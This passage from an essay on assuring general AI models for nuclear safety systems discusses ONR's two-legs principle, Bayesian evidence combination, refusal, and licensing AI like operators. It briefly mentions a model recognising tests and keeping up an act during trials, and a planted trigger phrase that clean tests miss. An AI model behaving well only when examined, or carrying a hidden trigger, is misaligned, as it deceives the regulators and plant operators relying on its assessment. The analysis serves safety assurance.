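so the confidence is 99.5%. But the assessors may be only 90% sure of the side-claim that the methods are different enough. Multiplying by 0.9 brings the confidence down to about 89.5%, which is lower than for testing alone. This seems too harsh, since the tests would still be worth something if the methods turned out to be similar.

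Now suppose that testing gives 99% confidence in a system and the production evidence gives only 50%. The doubts multiply to 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005, so the combined confidence is again 99.5%. By arithmetic alone, very good tests can make up for weak production evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby prevent this by requiring assessors to work in a fixed order. Assessors first look for defeaters and resolve them, or show that any remaining risk is negligible. They then check that the argument is logically sound, which requires them to accept every claim in it as true. They calculate probabilities only after that. An assessor with 50% confidence in a claim could not accept it as true, so the assessment would stop before the calculation began.

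This order also answers a criticism from Graydon and Holloway of NASA, who examined 12 earlier methods and found that all of them could give implausible results. For example, if an assessor averages 19 claims at 95% and one at 10%, the result is still 91%, even though the low figure might be the one that matters.

The two legs are rarely independent, because both depend on the specification. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with invented figures, in which a faulty program passes the tests 33% of the time, or 13% if the assessors first establish that the specification is easy to test against. The chance that a program is faulty despite passing then falls from 0.51% to 0.15%, so good production evidence makes the tests more informative.

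### The case for refusal

Khlaaf and other critics argue that general models cannot meet the standards for safety-critical systems, and that accepting weaker substitutes lowers those standards. On this view, the missing evidence is a reason to reject the model, and regulators have no duty to work around it.

Existing rules partly support this position. Under ONR's principle ESS.21, designers of safety systems should avoid complexity. Adelard takes this to mean that an operator should explain why it couldn't achieve the same function more simply without AI. Adelard also accepts that the risks may make AI infeasible in some safety-critical applications.

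The worry about weakening the requirements is reasonable. If ONR accepted a weak substitute for a minor system, the next applicant would cite it as a precedent for a more important one. Frontier AI also has no equivalent of aviation's DO-178C that sets how much assurance is enough. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers have to decide this themselves and have a commercial interest in the answer.

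For systems in class 1, the highest class, refusal and the present scheme lead to the same result. An inspector who applied ESS.27 strictly would reject a general model because nobody could show production excellence. The two approaches differ more over minor systems, where British operators already use office computers whose development they can't assess. Refusal can also do harm if the alternative is dangerous. Adelard notes that using machine learning to look for leaks of radioactive material may be clearly better than sending in a person. But a narrow model might suit that task, so the example is only a weak argument for using a general one.

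### Licensing AI as an operator

Plants trust people with important controls after training, examinations and supervised practice, even though nobody can inspect a trainee operator's brain or list everything that shaped it. If those steps are enough for a person, they might seem enough for an AI.

Adelard explored this idea briefly and described it as speculative. It took ONR's principles for human operators and asked what each would mean for a highly autonomous machine. Competence would have to come from verification and validation, with later checks that performance had not declined. Enough staff would mean redundant systems, and fatigue might mean a flat battery. Adelard thought a proper analysis might show that engineering principles were more appropriate.

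Examinations work for people because examiners already know a great deal about people. Someone who can explain how to cool a reactor after shutdown can almost certainly read a gauge and remember an instruction from ten minutes ago, so the examiner doesn't have to test these abilities. As in the earlier Bayesian examples, the examiner starts with a well-founded prior about a human candidate. A language model may answer the hard question and fail at something easy, so its pass is weaker evidence of abilities the exam didn't test.

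People also make different mistakes from each other, at least some of the time, so if one operator misreads an alarm, a colleague may notice. Two copies of a model have the same weights and are likely to misread the same alarm, as are copies at every other plant that uses the model. A developer can also replace a model overnight, whereas an operator changes little in the days after passing an examination.

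Every human candidate knows they are being examined and tries to make a good impression, so an AI's ability to recognize tests sets it apart less than it seems. Months of supervised work help show how a person normally behaves, because few people can keep up an act for that long. A similar trial would be useful for an AI, but a model doesn't get tired of behaving well, so a long trial would be weaker evidence than it is for a person.

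Even if the parallel were perfect, an AI with an operator's licence should have no more authority than a human operator. Under ONR's principle EHF.2, designers should minimise dependence on human action for keeping a plant safe. For fast-acting faults, ONR expects that nobody should have to intervene within the first 30 minutes. Conventional protection systems would therefore still have to satisfy both legs. Adelard suspects that EHF.2 rests on an unstated assumption that engineered systems are more trustworthy than people. Nobody has yet justified that assumption for AI.

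### May strong evidence excuse weak evidence?

Much of the dispute over whether to keep or replace the two legs is about form, because a dutyholder could write both legs as claims in a structured argument, which the task force already accepts. The substantive disagreement is over whether strong evidence for one leg may ever compensate for weak evidence for the other.

ONR lets other evidence replace process evidence only to a limited extent, since both legs must be sound. The task force says a licensee can sometimes omit evidence it would normally produce, if other evidence is enough to support the claim. But the licensee still has to consider process evidence, and can't choose its means and objectives "à la carte". Adelard's proposal could allow more substitution, depending on which claims ONR made compulsory. Licensing by examination would allow the most, because it would accept a model's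 performance in place of nearly all evidence about its training. Those who would refuse general models would not allow any substitution.

New evidence can reasonably replace missing evidence when both address the same doubt. Relabelling a sample of films can make up for lost labelling records, because both help to establish whether the labels are right. But clean results on tests that don't contain a particular trigger phrase can't replace evidence about whether someone planted it. Writing the doubts down as specific claims makes this difference easier to see, which is the best reason to adopt Adelard's approach.

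Detailed claims do not justify dropping the production leg, because assessors can write them only about doubts they have thought of. Many of those doubts come from studying how the supplier made the system, which assessors cannot do when the development process is closed. ONR could use detailed claims within each leg and still require both legs to be sound. This would make it clearer what an operator needs to show, but a general model whose developer shares nothing would be no easier to approve.
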